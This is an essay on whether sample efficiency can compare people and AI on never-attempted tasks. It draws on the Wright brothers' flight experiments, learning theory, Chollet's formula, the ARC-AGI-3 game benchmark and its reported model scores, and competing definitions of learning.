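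The brothers stopped trusting those figures and built a wind tunnel. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, they tried some 200 wing shapes in preliminary tests in the autumn of 1901, then formally tested 38 model wings. Wright and Wright report that they systematically measured nearly 50, at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5 degrees. That makes 19 angles and up to 950 combinations of wing and angle. NASA counts only about 30 models in the detailed tests, which would make about 570 combinations.

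In September and October 1902, the Wright brothers made nearly 1,000 glides with a new glider. If these lasted 10 to 20 seconds on average, their total time in the air was about three to six hours, much the same as Lilienthal's. On 14 December 1903, they launched their powered machine down a track on the side of a hill. Wilbur climbed too steeply, stalled and came down after 3.5 seconds. On 17 December, Orville took off from level ground into a strong wind and flew for 12 seconds.

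How many samples did the brothers have before that flight?

| Description of the task | What counts as a sample | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Take off from level ground in the 1903 machine, fly and land | An attempt from level ground in that machine | 0 |
| Control a winged machine in the air with a person on board | A glide or a powered attempt | More than 1,000 |
| Find out how air acts on wings, and use that to fly | A glide, a powered attempt or a wind-tunnel measurement | About 2,000 |

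The middle figure agrees with NASA's *Wright Brothers' 1900,1901 and 1902 Aircraft*, which gives over 1,000 piloted glides for the three years. The bottom figure adds the 950 combinations from the wind tunnel. It leaves out the preliminary tests, which would raise it further, and everything the brothers took from Lilienthal and others.

All three counts are legitimate. The Wrights succeeded with no samples under the narrowest description of the task, just as Byrnes says people do, but they had a great deal of relevant experience under the broader ones.

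The same is true of the wing on their 1902 glider. None of the models in the wind tunnel had exactly its shape, as Wilbur told his friend Octave Chanute in a letter quoted in *Winging it?* by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. So the brothers had hundreds of measurements of similar wings, but none of the wing they built.

Describing a task broadly lets more samples count, but some of them may not help. Samuel Langley, a scientist who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had flown powered models before he built a full-size machine, which failed. A design that works as a model may not work at full size. Doubling a model's length multiplies the power it needs by about eight, according to *Wright Brothers National Memorial* (East, 1961). Anyone who counted Langley's model flights as samples of manned flight would have overestimated how well prepared he was.

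Useful experience can also come from work that few people would have thought relevant to the new task. When the sprockets on the Wrights' propeller shafts kept working loose in November 1903, the brothers fixed them with the cement they used on bicycle tyres.

So the objection is partly right. Until someone settles how to describe a new task, the number of samples behind a success can be almost anything, and people who choose the description afterwards can make a learner look as efficient or inefficient as they like. But this is also true of familiar tasks, and once the description is fixed, the number of samples is no longer arbitrary.

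### Attempts produce samples

The objection also overlooks that each attempt is itself a sample, so a task that starts with no samples has some by the time the learner succeeds. On 17 December 1903, the Wright brothers made four flights in about an hour and a half, taking turns, with Orville first. The flights lasted 12, just under 13, 15 and 59 seconds, and the distance rose from 120 feet on the first to 852 on the last.

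These flights form a learning curve for a task that, defined most narrowly, still had no samples at half past ten that morning. Orville blamed the erratic course of his first flight partly on the gusty air and partly on his lack of experience with the machine, whose front rudder tended to swing too far. On the last flight, Wilbur had much better control after the first 300 feet.

The curve is rough because it mixes two pilots and the wind dropped from 27 to 24 miles an hour between the first flight and the last. But we can choose a criterion, such as 30 seconds in the air, and count the attempts needed to reach it. The pair reached it on their fourth flight from level ground, or their fifth powered attempt if we include the one on the hill. Wilbur reached it on his third attempt.

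When a learner fails at first and then improves, we can measure sample efficiency in the usual way, even if nobody had attempted the task before. This fits Greenblatt's reply that we can compare learners wherever some learning takes place.

The learner also has some control over which samples it gets. The Wrights used a wind tunnel to compare many wings within a few weeks, without risk of injury, instead of continuing to build and crash full-size gliders. Counting only flights leaves out much of the work that made them succeed, but adding wind-tunnel measurements to glides treats a workshop reading as equal to a dangerous descent from a sand hill. Either count is valid, as long as a comparison with another learner uses the same one for both.

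Counting attempts does not help when a learner succeeds the first time. The Wright brothers came close to this with their propellers. They had hoped to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but found that the engineers had only formulas based on trial and error. The brothers could not run a long series of experiments, so they spent months arguing about the theory, and sometimes each converted the other. By their own account, they then designed their first propellers entirely by calculation. The propellers turned 66% of the power they received into useful work, about a third more than Maxim's or Langley's.

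Other people had built propellers, so the task was not new to the world, but the Wright brothers succeeded without making any trial propellers of their own. Their wing measurements helped, because a propeller is in effect a wing that moves in a spiral. We can't tell from the number of trials how much of their success came from those measurements and how much from their months of argument.

### Averaging over a family of tasks

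We can define sample efficiency as an average over a family of related tasks, rather than for one task at a time. A new task in the family then has an expected sample efficiency before anyone has attempted it.

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, works out the mathematics of learning from such a family, which he calls an environment. In the ordinary PAC framework, the learner starts with one set of candidate rules. Baxter instead gives it a collection of such sets and lets it find out from many tasks which set suits them all. A probability distribution Q states how likely the learner is to meet each task. The learner draws n tasks from Q, receives m examples of each, and picks a set of rules H. It tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

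er_Q(H) = the average, over tasks drawn from Q, of the lowest error that any rule in H achieves

If this quantity is small, H contains a good rule for most of the tasks the learner is likely to meet, including tasks it has not seen yet. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) uses the phrase "learning to learn" for the ability to learn new tasks after seeing enough examples of enough other tasks.

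Suppose an email company has many customers. Each has different trigger words, but they all come from the same five of the 20 suspicious words. The learner does not know which five, so it starts with 15,504 possible sets of 32 rules, one set for each way to choose five words from 20. Once it has seen enough mail from enough customers, it can tell which set is right.

Now a new customer signs up, and no labelled mail from that customer exists. A learner that has seen other customers has only 32 rules left to consider, so by the formula from the spam example, about 130 examples will be enough. A learner that has seen no other customers has to consider all 21,700 rules with up to five trigger words, and the formula gives 260 examples. We can therefore compare the two learners on this customer's mail before either has seen any of it.

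Baxter also shows how the number of examples needed per task falls as the number of tasks grows. He considers neural networks that learn a shared set of features, meaning properties of the input that are useful for every task. Leaving out constant factors, k + W/n examples per task are enough, where k is the number of features, W is the number of weights that define them, and n is the number of tasks. With 50 features and 100,000 weights, that comes to 100,050 examples for one task but 150 per task for a thousand tasks. Once the network has learned good features, a new task takes about 50 examples, although the number of tasks needed to learn such features reliably also grows with W.

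As a practical example, Baxter cites an experiment in which a program used 400 Japanese characters to learn a measure of how similar characters are. It then used that measure, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

The guarantee only covers new tasks from the same environment. It also applies only to the average across tasks, so results on some tasks could be very bad. If the average in the formula above is 2%, as many as one task in ten could have a lowest error of 20% or more. A task that nobody has attempted might be one of those, or might not belong to the environment.

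### Why someone has to choose the family

The choice of task family can also change which learner needs fewer samples on average. Suppose learner A needs 10 samples for a puzzle and 1,000 for a physical skill, while learner B needs 100 for either. If 95% of the tasks in the family are puzzles, A needs about 60 samples on average, fewer than B. If half are puzzles, A needs 505, about five times as many as B.

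Averaging over every possible task does not avoid the choice, because all learners then do equally well on examples they haven't seen. David Wolpert published this result in the 1990s as part of the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a learner sees the labels of two emails and then guesses the label of a third. There are eight ways to label three emails as spam or not spam. Whichever two labels the learner sees, two of the eight remain possible, and the third email is spam in one of them and not in the other. A learner that always guesses "spam" is therefore right in four of the eight cases, and so is a learner that always copies the label of the first email.

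The same holds for any other method. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) states that every learning algorithm has each possible level of error in equally many situations. According to *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), this is because every situation in which a method does well has an inverse in which it does badly.

This calculation treats all eight labellings as equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects that such an assumption makes past data useless as evidence. After a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one. Hardly anyone believes that. The theorems still show that a ranking of learners depends on which tasks one expects them to face, but they don't show that all learners are equally good in the actual world.

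*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this dependence as a formula. Performance depends on the inner product of two lists of numbers, each with one entry for every possible true rule. To compute it, one multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Roughly, a learner does well if it favours the rules that are in fact likely to be true.

The 2011 paper proposes Occam's razor as a better assumption, under which simple rules are more likely than complicated ones. That is a reasonable default, but how simple a rule looks depends on the language used to write it. Baxter's method also requires a choice, because someone has to supply the collection of candidate sets, which he calls the learner's "hyper-bias". He argues that this is often far easier than choosing the right set directly. His argument is convincing for handwriting, where the tasks closely resemble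 one another.

Averaging a learner's performance over a family of tasks is much less convincing when the family is all tasks nobody has attempted. There is no list of them to sample from at random, and people tend to choose ones they think they might manage. Researchers can make new tasks, such as games, which partly solves the problem. But the average then describes how well a learner does on the sort of task researchers make, which may have little to do with inventing an aeroplane.

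### Undefined, unmeasurable or uninformative

A measure can fail because it is undefined, because nobody can find out its value, or because its value is not useful. These failures occur in different cases, but the conclusion that sample efficiency "cannot rank learners" on never-attempted tasks does not distinguish between them.

If sample efficiency means performance gained per sample, it is undefined for a learner that succeeds with no samples, because we cannot divide by zero. Defining it as the number of samples needed to reach the criterion avoids this problem, since the same success scores zero. An unspecified task is a more serious problem. For example, we can't say how sample-efficient the Wright brothers were until we decide whether to count 0, 1,000 or 2,000 samples.

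Sample efficiency relative to people can't be measured without a human learning curve. It makes sense to ask how many flights a typical engineer of 1903 would have needed to stay in the air for 30 seconds in the Wrights' machine, but nobody can now run the experiment. The same problem arises if an AI system makes a discovery and someone asks whether it learned as efficiently as a person would have. Researchers may know exactly how many attempts the system made and still have no human figure to compare it with.

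Sample efficiency can't distinguish between learners who all succeed at the first attempt, because they all score zero. As the spam example showed, a score of zero may only reflect what a learner already knew.

None of these problems arises when two learners start from known states, fail at first and then improve at the same clearly described task, even if nobody had attempted that task a week earlier.

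### Scoring success at the first attempt

We can still score first attempts by giving each learner 100 tasks that nobody has attempted and counting how many it completes without practice. A learner that completes 30 ranks above one that completes 20. Machine learning researchers use the term "zero-shot" for performance without any examples of the task.

The zero-shot score measures how well a system does on its first attempt, not how much it improves with practice. Suppose system A succeeds in 40% of its first attempts and 45% of its tenth attempts, while system B goes from 10% to 80%. A has a much better zero-shot score, but B has learned far more. A is the better choice for someone who needs a task done once, with no chance to practise, but B is better for someone who can allow ten attempts.

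A success rate also requires a clear definition of success. Orville claimed the flight of 17 December as the first in which a machine carrying a man had taken off under its own power, flown forward without losing speed and landed at a point as high as where it started. Without the last condition, a long descent from a hill might count as a flight. The attempt on 14 December failed by this standard because it ended well below its starting point.

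We can learn little about a learner's success rate from a single success. If a learner attempts one task and succeeds, we can rule out only success rates below 5% with 95% confidence. A useful estimate needs many tasks, and someone has to choose them, so the estimate again depends on which family of tasks they draw from.

It also needs a record of the failures, which comparisons with people often leave out. Many people attempt things nobody has done before, and we mostly hear about the ones who succeed. Anyone who uses the Wright brothers as evidence of what people can do without samples should also count Maxim, Ader, Langley, Lilienthal and Pilcher. If an AI system gets credit only for its own successes, we should compare it with one person or one team, not with the best result from everyone who ever tried.

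## Measuring people and AI on games new to both

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by inventing a task, such as a new game. The game starts as a zero-sample task for both people and AI systems because no one has practised it. Researchers can watch every attempt, record the failures, and have a human learning curve a week later.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, set out the theory behind such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like through training data or built-in knowledge. He instead defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning the skill a learner gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to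 this, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it, which is enough for comparing learners.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. S is the shortest program that performs a task at a chosen skill level, θ, and H(S) is the information in S, in bits. H(S given X) is the number of bits that someone who already has X still needs to produce S.

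| Term | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Priors, P | [H(S) − H(S given the learner's starting state)] / H(S) | The share of the solution that the learner has before it starts |
| Experience, E | The sum, over all training steps, of [H(S given its current state) − H(S given its current state and the new data)] / H(S) | The useful information it receives that it does not already have |
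| Generalisation difficulty, GD | H(S given the training solution and the learner's starting state) / H(S) | The share of the solution it still lacks if it knows only its priors and the simplest answer to its training cases |

The training solution is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training cases. For one task and one course of training, the learner scores

ω × θ × GD / (P + E)

where ω is a weight that someone chooses for the task. Training can go in many ways, so the formula adds up the results of all the courses that end in success, each multiplied by its probability. Intelligence is then the average over a chosen range of tasks.

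Suppose S contains 100 bits. Learner A starts with 20 of them (P = 0.2) and takes in the other 80 during training (E = 0.8). The training solution and A's priors together would still lack 30 of the 100 bits, so GD is 0.3. A's ratio is 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.30. Learner B starts from the same state but forgets what it learned in the first round of training and has to take in the same 80 bits again, so its E is 1.6. Its ratio is 0.3 / (0.2 + 1.6), or 0.17.

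Experience here therefore differs from a count of samples, because repeating a lesson the learner has already absorbed adds nothing to E. But whoever applies the formula still has to choose the weights and the range of tasks, just as someone has to choose the family of tasks in Baxter's average.

### Success with no experience

Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience, so it can still score a learner with no experience. Dividing by experience alone would mean dividing by zero. With no training cases, the training solution contributes nothing, so GD equals 1 − P and the ratio becomes (1 − P)/P. A learner that started with half of the solution would apparently score 1.

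But a learner that works out the whole solution without any data did not, in this sense of information, start with only half of it. Its starting state, plus a short instruction to run it, is enough to produce the solution, and algorithmic information theory ignores how long the run takes. P is therefore close to 1, GD is close to 0, and so is the score. (This assumes that the learner finds something near the shortest solution and doesn't get there by luck.)

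So Chollet's formula gives almost no credit for succeeding with zero samples, the case Byrnes asked about. An engineer who spends months deriving a propeller from known physics scores the same as one who arrives with the finished drawings. That makes sense as an account of learning from data, but it leaves out much of what people admire in an invention.

The formula also requires a success threshold and a known solution, because all three terms divide by H(S), the amount of information in a successful solution. No general method can find the shortest program for a task, but any working program gives an upper limit on the shortest one's length. A task nobody has attempted has no working program to provide that limit. In 1902 someone could have set the threshold for powered flight at 30 seconds in the air, but could not have said how many bits a solution would take. The designer of a game,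 by contrast, knows what counts as winning and at least one way to win.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with his theory. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released a harder set in 2025 and replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 of these games, or "environments". The foundation has made 25 public, uses 55 to test commercial models, and keeps another 55 more closely guarded for its competition.

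Each environment is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or selects a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The AI system is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

The designers tried to rely only on priors that everyone shares: that objects persist, that one thing can be inside another, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". The priors they kept still suit people very well, since the platform game of Dubey and colleagues showed how much people rely on recognising objects.

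The designers considered two environments too similar if one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This is a very lenient test. A program that solves both games also solves each one alone, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solution to either. Suppose the shortest solutions have 1,000 lines each and a joint program has 1,200. The games then have 800 lines in common, but the pair still passes, because only a joint program of 1,000 lines would fail. The test catches near-duplicates within the benchmark, but it doesn't measure how closely an environment resembles the games in a model's training data.

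### The human baseline and the score

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. Ten people tried each environment that it kept, with no instructions and one attempt each. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. An environment qualified if at least two people completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore means that some people solved each one, and a typical person might not solve them all.

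Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model's reasoning and tool use between moves don't count. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and uses the upper median as its baseline, such as the third of five. If only three of the ten people complete a level, the baseline is the second-best player of the ten, so on hard levels an AI system has to match someone quite good.

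If the baseline is h actions and the AI system takes a, its score for the level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 30, h/a is 0.667 and the score is 44%. With 40 actions, the score would be 25%. The foundation stops a run after five times the human median number of actions for the level, so any level the system completes scores at least about 4%. A system that beats the baseline earns a bonus. The foundation describes the maximum as 115%, but the printed formula squares 1.15, which allows 132%.

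Later levels count for more, so the weights in a five-level environment are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%. Because it failed the fifth level, it can't score more than 10/15, however few actions it takes on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all environments.

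Very different players can get the same score. A system could get 62.7% by completing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on levels that carry 62.7% of the weight and failing the others.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

No frontier model reached 1% when the benchmark came out. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, under an earlier rule that compared models with the second-best of the ten people. The April version of the foundation's paper uses the median rule and ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 0.50%. Since a completed level earns at least about 4% of its weight, Opus 4.6 completed at most about an eighth of the benchmark by weight.

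The newsletter writer Alberto lists the scores of the next few models up to July in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Later that month, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September.

| Reported in 2026 | Model and set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
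| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, official set-up | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own set-up | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and manages the information carried over between turns. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it selected. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's internal reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work. The model, the games and the human baseline were the same with both harnesses.

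ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did. With the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up. This suggests that Astra could work out nearly all the games, but that the Standard harness repeatedly made it lose track of what it had worked out.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and that the model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material. OpenAI's post is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

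The Standard harness gives all models the same conditions, so it is better for comparing models with each other. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person at the testing centre also remembers what they were thinking one move ago. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for the benchmark, though he sees "a potential parity issue" when each company uses its own.

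He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark because they may contain a person's solution to it. On one public environment, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another, it scored 0% either way. The foundation concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. But the Duke researchers had built their harnesses around three other environments, so this one apparently carried over to one new game but not to another.

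If we accept the higher score, Astra learns these games in about as few actions as people do. ARC Prize reports that Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It also did a lot of reasoning that the score doesn't count, and that run cost about $340 per environment.

### Whether the games are new to the models

Once the benchmark is public, developers can see what it looks like and train models for it. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, deliberately or not. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids as arrays of digits. The prompt didn't mention the benchmark or any colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the benchmark uses for those digits.

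The model must have learned this colour scheme in training, which is unsurprising because many of the puzzles are public. This doesn't show that it had seen the private ones. But a developer can prepare a model for the private puzzles without access to them, by having a model generate millions of similar puzzles, checking the answers automatically and training on the reasoning that led to correct ones. A model prepared this way has trained on millions of similar puzzles but none of the private ones, so the number of samples we count depends on how narrowly we describe the task.

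ARC-AGI-3 makes such preparation harder, because its private environments use mostly different mechanics from the public ones, but it may still be possible. Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was in development after the format became public. ARC Prize attributed its score to better reasoning, but The Decoder also cites results from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. Astra came out even later, so its score may also reflect such training.

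People also bring practice to a new game. Anyone who has played video games expects the first level to teach the controls and the later ones to build on it. But outsiders don't know how much related practice a commercial model has had.

### Steps to the first win

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 32 people who had learned simple video games in a brain scanner. They gave the same games to eight reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. There were seven different games, but the study counts twelve because five appear in both halves of the data. Each game has nine levels, and later levels add new rules. People saw coloured squares and had to find out what each did. The models received the same information as text.

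These games were less new than those in ARC-AGI-3. They come from the collection that Tsividis and colleagues used to test EMPA, the program with human-like assumptions, and their full rules are online. One adapts *Zelda* and another *Lemmings*. Replacing object names with colours makes the games harder to recognise, but a model's training data may still have included descriptions of them.

For each level, Botos and colleagues counted the steps each learner took up to its first win. They then compared each learner's distribution of step counts with the human one using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the counts in one distribution must shift to turn it into the other. They computed it on a logarithmic scale, so it corresponds to a typical ratio between the learner's step counts and people's. The ratios below assume natural logarithms, which fit the step counts in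 the study.

| Learner | Distance from people | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closest reasoning model | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, the furthest reasoning model | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| DDQN, a deep reinforcement learning program | 3.07 | 22 |
| EfficientZero, a deep reinforcement learning program that plans ahead | 3.22 | 25 |

The reasoning models look very close to people, but unsolved levels bias the measure. A level that a learner never wins has no step count, so it is left out of that learner's results. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, won only 12 of 108 levels. Its median for those wins, averaged over the games, was 61 steps, compared with 73 for people. It looks faster than people mainly because it failed the levels that would have taken longest. The human counts also leave out failures, since people had only 60 seconds per level and did not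 win about a quarter of them. V4-Pro has the smallest distance but was not among the three models that solved the most levels.

The reasoning models' solve rates ranged from 11% to 65%, compared with 75% for people. This comparison is biased against the models. People moved on after 60 seconds whether they had won or not, so they got to try all nine levels. A model had to win twice in a row to reach the next level, so a model stuck on level four also failed levels five to nine without playing them. Elsewhere in their study, Botos and colleagues report rates of 87% for the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, and 76% for people, apparently because they count only the levels a model reached. The 87% is consistent with this, because if V3.2 won 70 levels and got stuck at most once in each of 12 games, it won at least 85% of the levels it played.

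Counting the levels a learner has completed after a given number of steps is safer, because learners that get stuck stay in the figures. By that measure, the best reasoning models kept close to people over 1,600 steps, while the deep reinforcement learning programs rarely got past the first two or three levels. The comparison still isn't exact. To treat people the same way, the researchers ignored everything a person did after the first level they didn't win twice in a row, so someone who won once just before the 60 seconds ran out counted as stuck.

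In the main results, the models also had help from their prompt, which described how grid games of this kind generally work and gave hints about discovering rules, but did not give the rules of the particular game. People probably knew much of this already, so the prompt may have made their starting knowledge more equal. At least one model, DeepSeek V3.2, could manage without the hints. In a run of the *Zelda* game with a minimal prompt, it wrote more than 12,000 characters of reasoning about which of three coloured objects it controlled before making its first move. It then moved up, noted that the dark blue object had moved, and won the level within about 33 steps.

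Keeping the reasoning made a large difference, as it did in the tests of Astra. V3.2's solve rate fell from 65% to 18% when the researchers switched off its reasoning, so that it saw only its past observations and actions.

People also learned more from winning a level. After that, they needed a median of 32 steps for each further win on it, compared with 45 to 88 for the reasoning models. Some of the smaller models repeated the exact route of their first win, detours included, even when a shorter one had appeared in their reasoning. A test that stopped at the first win would not have shown this difference.

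### Games that people already play

ARC-AGI-3 avoids existing games, whereas *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) starts from them. It proposes testing AI on all the games that people might design for one another, weighted by how likely people are to make and share each one. The paper chooses this family of tasks openly, and the choice favours people because each game is one that some people can learn and enjoy.

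As a first step, the researchers had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular phone and computer games, then played and corrected them. Each of 106 people played ten of the games for two minutes each. Seven models played all 100, and the game paused every second while a model chose its next moves. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people.

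The 8.5% is a geometric mean with a floor of 1% for each game, so total failures lower it a lot. A model that scored 25% on 65 games and 1% on the other 35 would average 8.1%. The actual results were similar. Models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and usually scored 10–30% of the human level on the others.

The models in the study date from 2025, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. The scores also mix learning during the two minutes with skills that both sides already had. The original games all had at least 10,000 reviews, so many of the people had probably played something similar, and the models received a description of each game.

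### From games to tasks without a control group

Invented games are unusual among new tasks because the designer already knows a solution, the program shows when the player has won, and a player who fails can start again within seconds. The ARC Prize Foundation also sent candidate environments back for changes if fewer than two people could finish them, so people were certain to do reasonably well on the final set. We can't use that set to estimate how often people succeed at new tasks in general, and it excludes tasks that an AI system could do but people could not.

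A perfect score on games that take a few minutes shows that a learner can explore, form a theory and act on it without any earlier record of the task. It doesn't show how the learner would cope with a task like the Wright brothers'. When they built their first glider, nobody knew whether powered flight would work, a failure could kill them, and the answer took more than three years. But a system that can't learn this way on a small game, where it can retry without penalty, seems unlikely to do so on an expensive machine.

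That last inference is weaker for AI systems than for people. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem, when it was getting low scores on ARC-AGI-3. A person who could do that would have little trouble with puzzle games. The harness explains part of the low score, but even 38.3% is far below the human baseline. For the conjecture, the model could also draw on a huge mathematical literature, including other people's failed attempts, while in the games it had only a grid to work from. So a system can solve a problem no one had solved before and still be slower than untrained people on a task that is new to both.

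Researchers could test how well results from games apply to other tasks by changing the games one step at a time. They could require more resources for each attempt, remove the signal that the player has won, or lengthen the task from minutes to weeks. If people and AI systems ranked the same at each step, it would be more reasonable to expect the same ranking on a task that nobody can set up as a test. But each step would make it harder to recruit people for the control group.

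## Where learning ends and other abilities begin

DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned at length before its first move in the *Zelda* game, then won the level within about 33 steps. The step count excludes that reasoning, so a program that found the same route by luck would get the same count. ARC-AGI-3 also leaves reasoning out of its count. If a success comes from reasoning, the number of samples before it doesn't measure how well the learner learns.

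Suppose a lock has a three-digit combination, and a note beside it says the digits rise from left to right, add up to 9 and multiply to 24. Anna works out that only 2, 3 and 4 fit, and opens the lock on her first try. Ben doesn't see the note. He starts at 000, counts upwards and opens the lock on his 235th try. If we call this learning, Anna is 235 times as sample-efficient as Ben. But she succeeded by doing arithmetic, and we still don't know how many recordings she would need to hear before she could tell birds apart by their songs.

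Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes seems to exclude Anna, since he agreed that the comparison means nothing where people use no learning. Anyone applying that rule has to decide which successes involve learning, and researchers define learning differently.

### Three definitions of learning

Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* presents Tom Mitchell's definition, a standard one in the field, under which a program learns if experience makes it better at some class of tasks, according to a stated measure of performance. A spam filter has learned if it mislabels fewer emails after seeing more examples, but not if it improves because a programmer fixed a bug.

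Showing improvement requires comparing at least two performances, so success at the first attempt doesn't show learning by itself. Earlier practice at other tasks may have caused the success, but then someone has to decide whether those tasks belong to the same class as the new one.

Mitchell's wording leaves open what counts as experience. *Definition of machine learning* gives the example of a chess program that plays against itself, and those games bring in nothing from outside the computer. The wording also doesn't require the improvement to last. Herbert Simon's 1983 definition, which Maclin quotes in *Machine Learning*, does, because the change has to make the system more effective "the next time". The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Machine learning* goes further and ties learning to changes in a program's underlying knowledge structures.

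Psychologists have often defined learning as a change inside the organism, such as a new association in memory. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, the psychologist Jan De Houwer objects that different systems probably store information in different ways, which makes their learning very difficult to compare. He favours a functional definition, under which a system has learned when regular features of its environment have changed how it responds.

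A regularity is anything beyond a single stimulus at a single moment, such as a sound that keeps returning or an action that brings a reward. Someone who jumps at one loud bang has reacted to an experience without learning anything. A baby's grip reflex disappears with age, which counts as learning only if the cause is repeated touching of the palm rather than brain maturation that would have happened anyway. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the amount of touching and keep everything else the same.

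The functional definition covers changes for the worse, so someone who acquires a fear of harmless spiders has learned. It also covers delayed effects. Rats that explore a maze with no food in it may show no sign of learning until food appears there. They then find it faster than rats that have never seen the maze.

Both definitions start from experience, but Tania Lombrozo's *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024) is about learning without any new observation. For example, if three interlocking gears sit in a row and the left one turns clockwise, the right one does too. Most people work this out by imagining the gears in motion. Lombrozo discusses four ways to learn by thinking: explaining something to oneself, simulating it, comparing cases and reasoning. Her examples include GPT-4, which first answered that 420 is not 60% of 700, then did the multiplication and corrected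 itself without any feedback.

Lombrozo resolves the apparent paradox of learning from what one already has in mind by arguing that thinking puts information into a form the learner can use. Someone who converts XLVIII into 48 gains no information about the number, but can now see at once that it is even and multiply it by the method taught at school. She argues that minds need to do this because they have limited time and memory and don't know what they will need later. A learner without those limits could draw every conclusion as soon as it had the premises.

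Learning by thinking is hard to isolate in an experiment. In most studies of analogy, as Lombrozo notes, researchers supply the analogy, so participants get information as well as something to think about. Better-controlled studies give everyone the same examples and prompt only some people to compare them. In one, people who listed the similarities and differences between two groups of robots were more likely to discover a subtle rule that separated the groups.

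### The same cases under each definition

The definitions disagree about quite ordinary activities.

| Case | Mitchell's definition | Functional definition | Learning by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads a manual once and can then work the machine | Yes, if reading is experience | Yes | No, because the manual is new input |
| A mathematician works out a proof without new information | Only if the work is experience and helps with later problems | Unclear | Yes |
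| A player plans a chess move and then forgets the plan | No | No | Yes |
| A model picks up a notation from an example in its input | Yes, while the example is there | Yes, while the example is there | No, because the example is new input |
| An agent solves the same problem again each day because it stores nothing | No | No | Yes, every day |

The manual is the easiest case, but even a manual works only because its reader has years of experience with language. "Press the red button" and "never press the red button" contain almost the same words but produce opposite behaviour.

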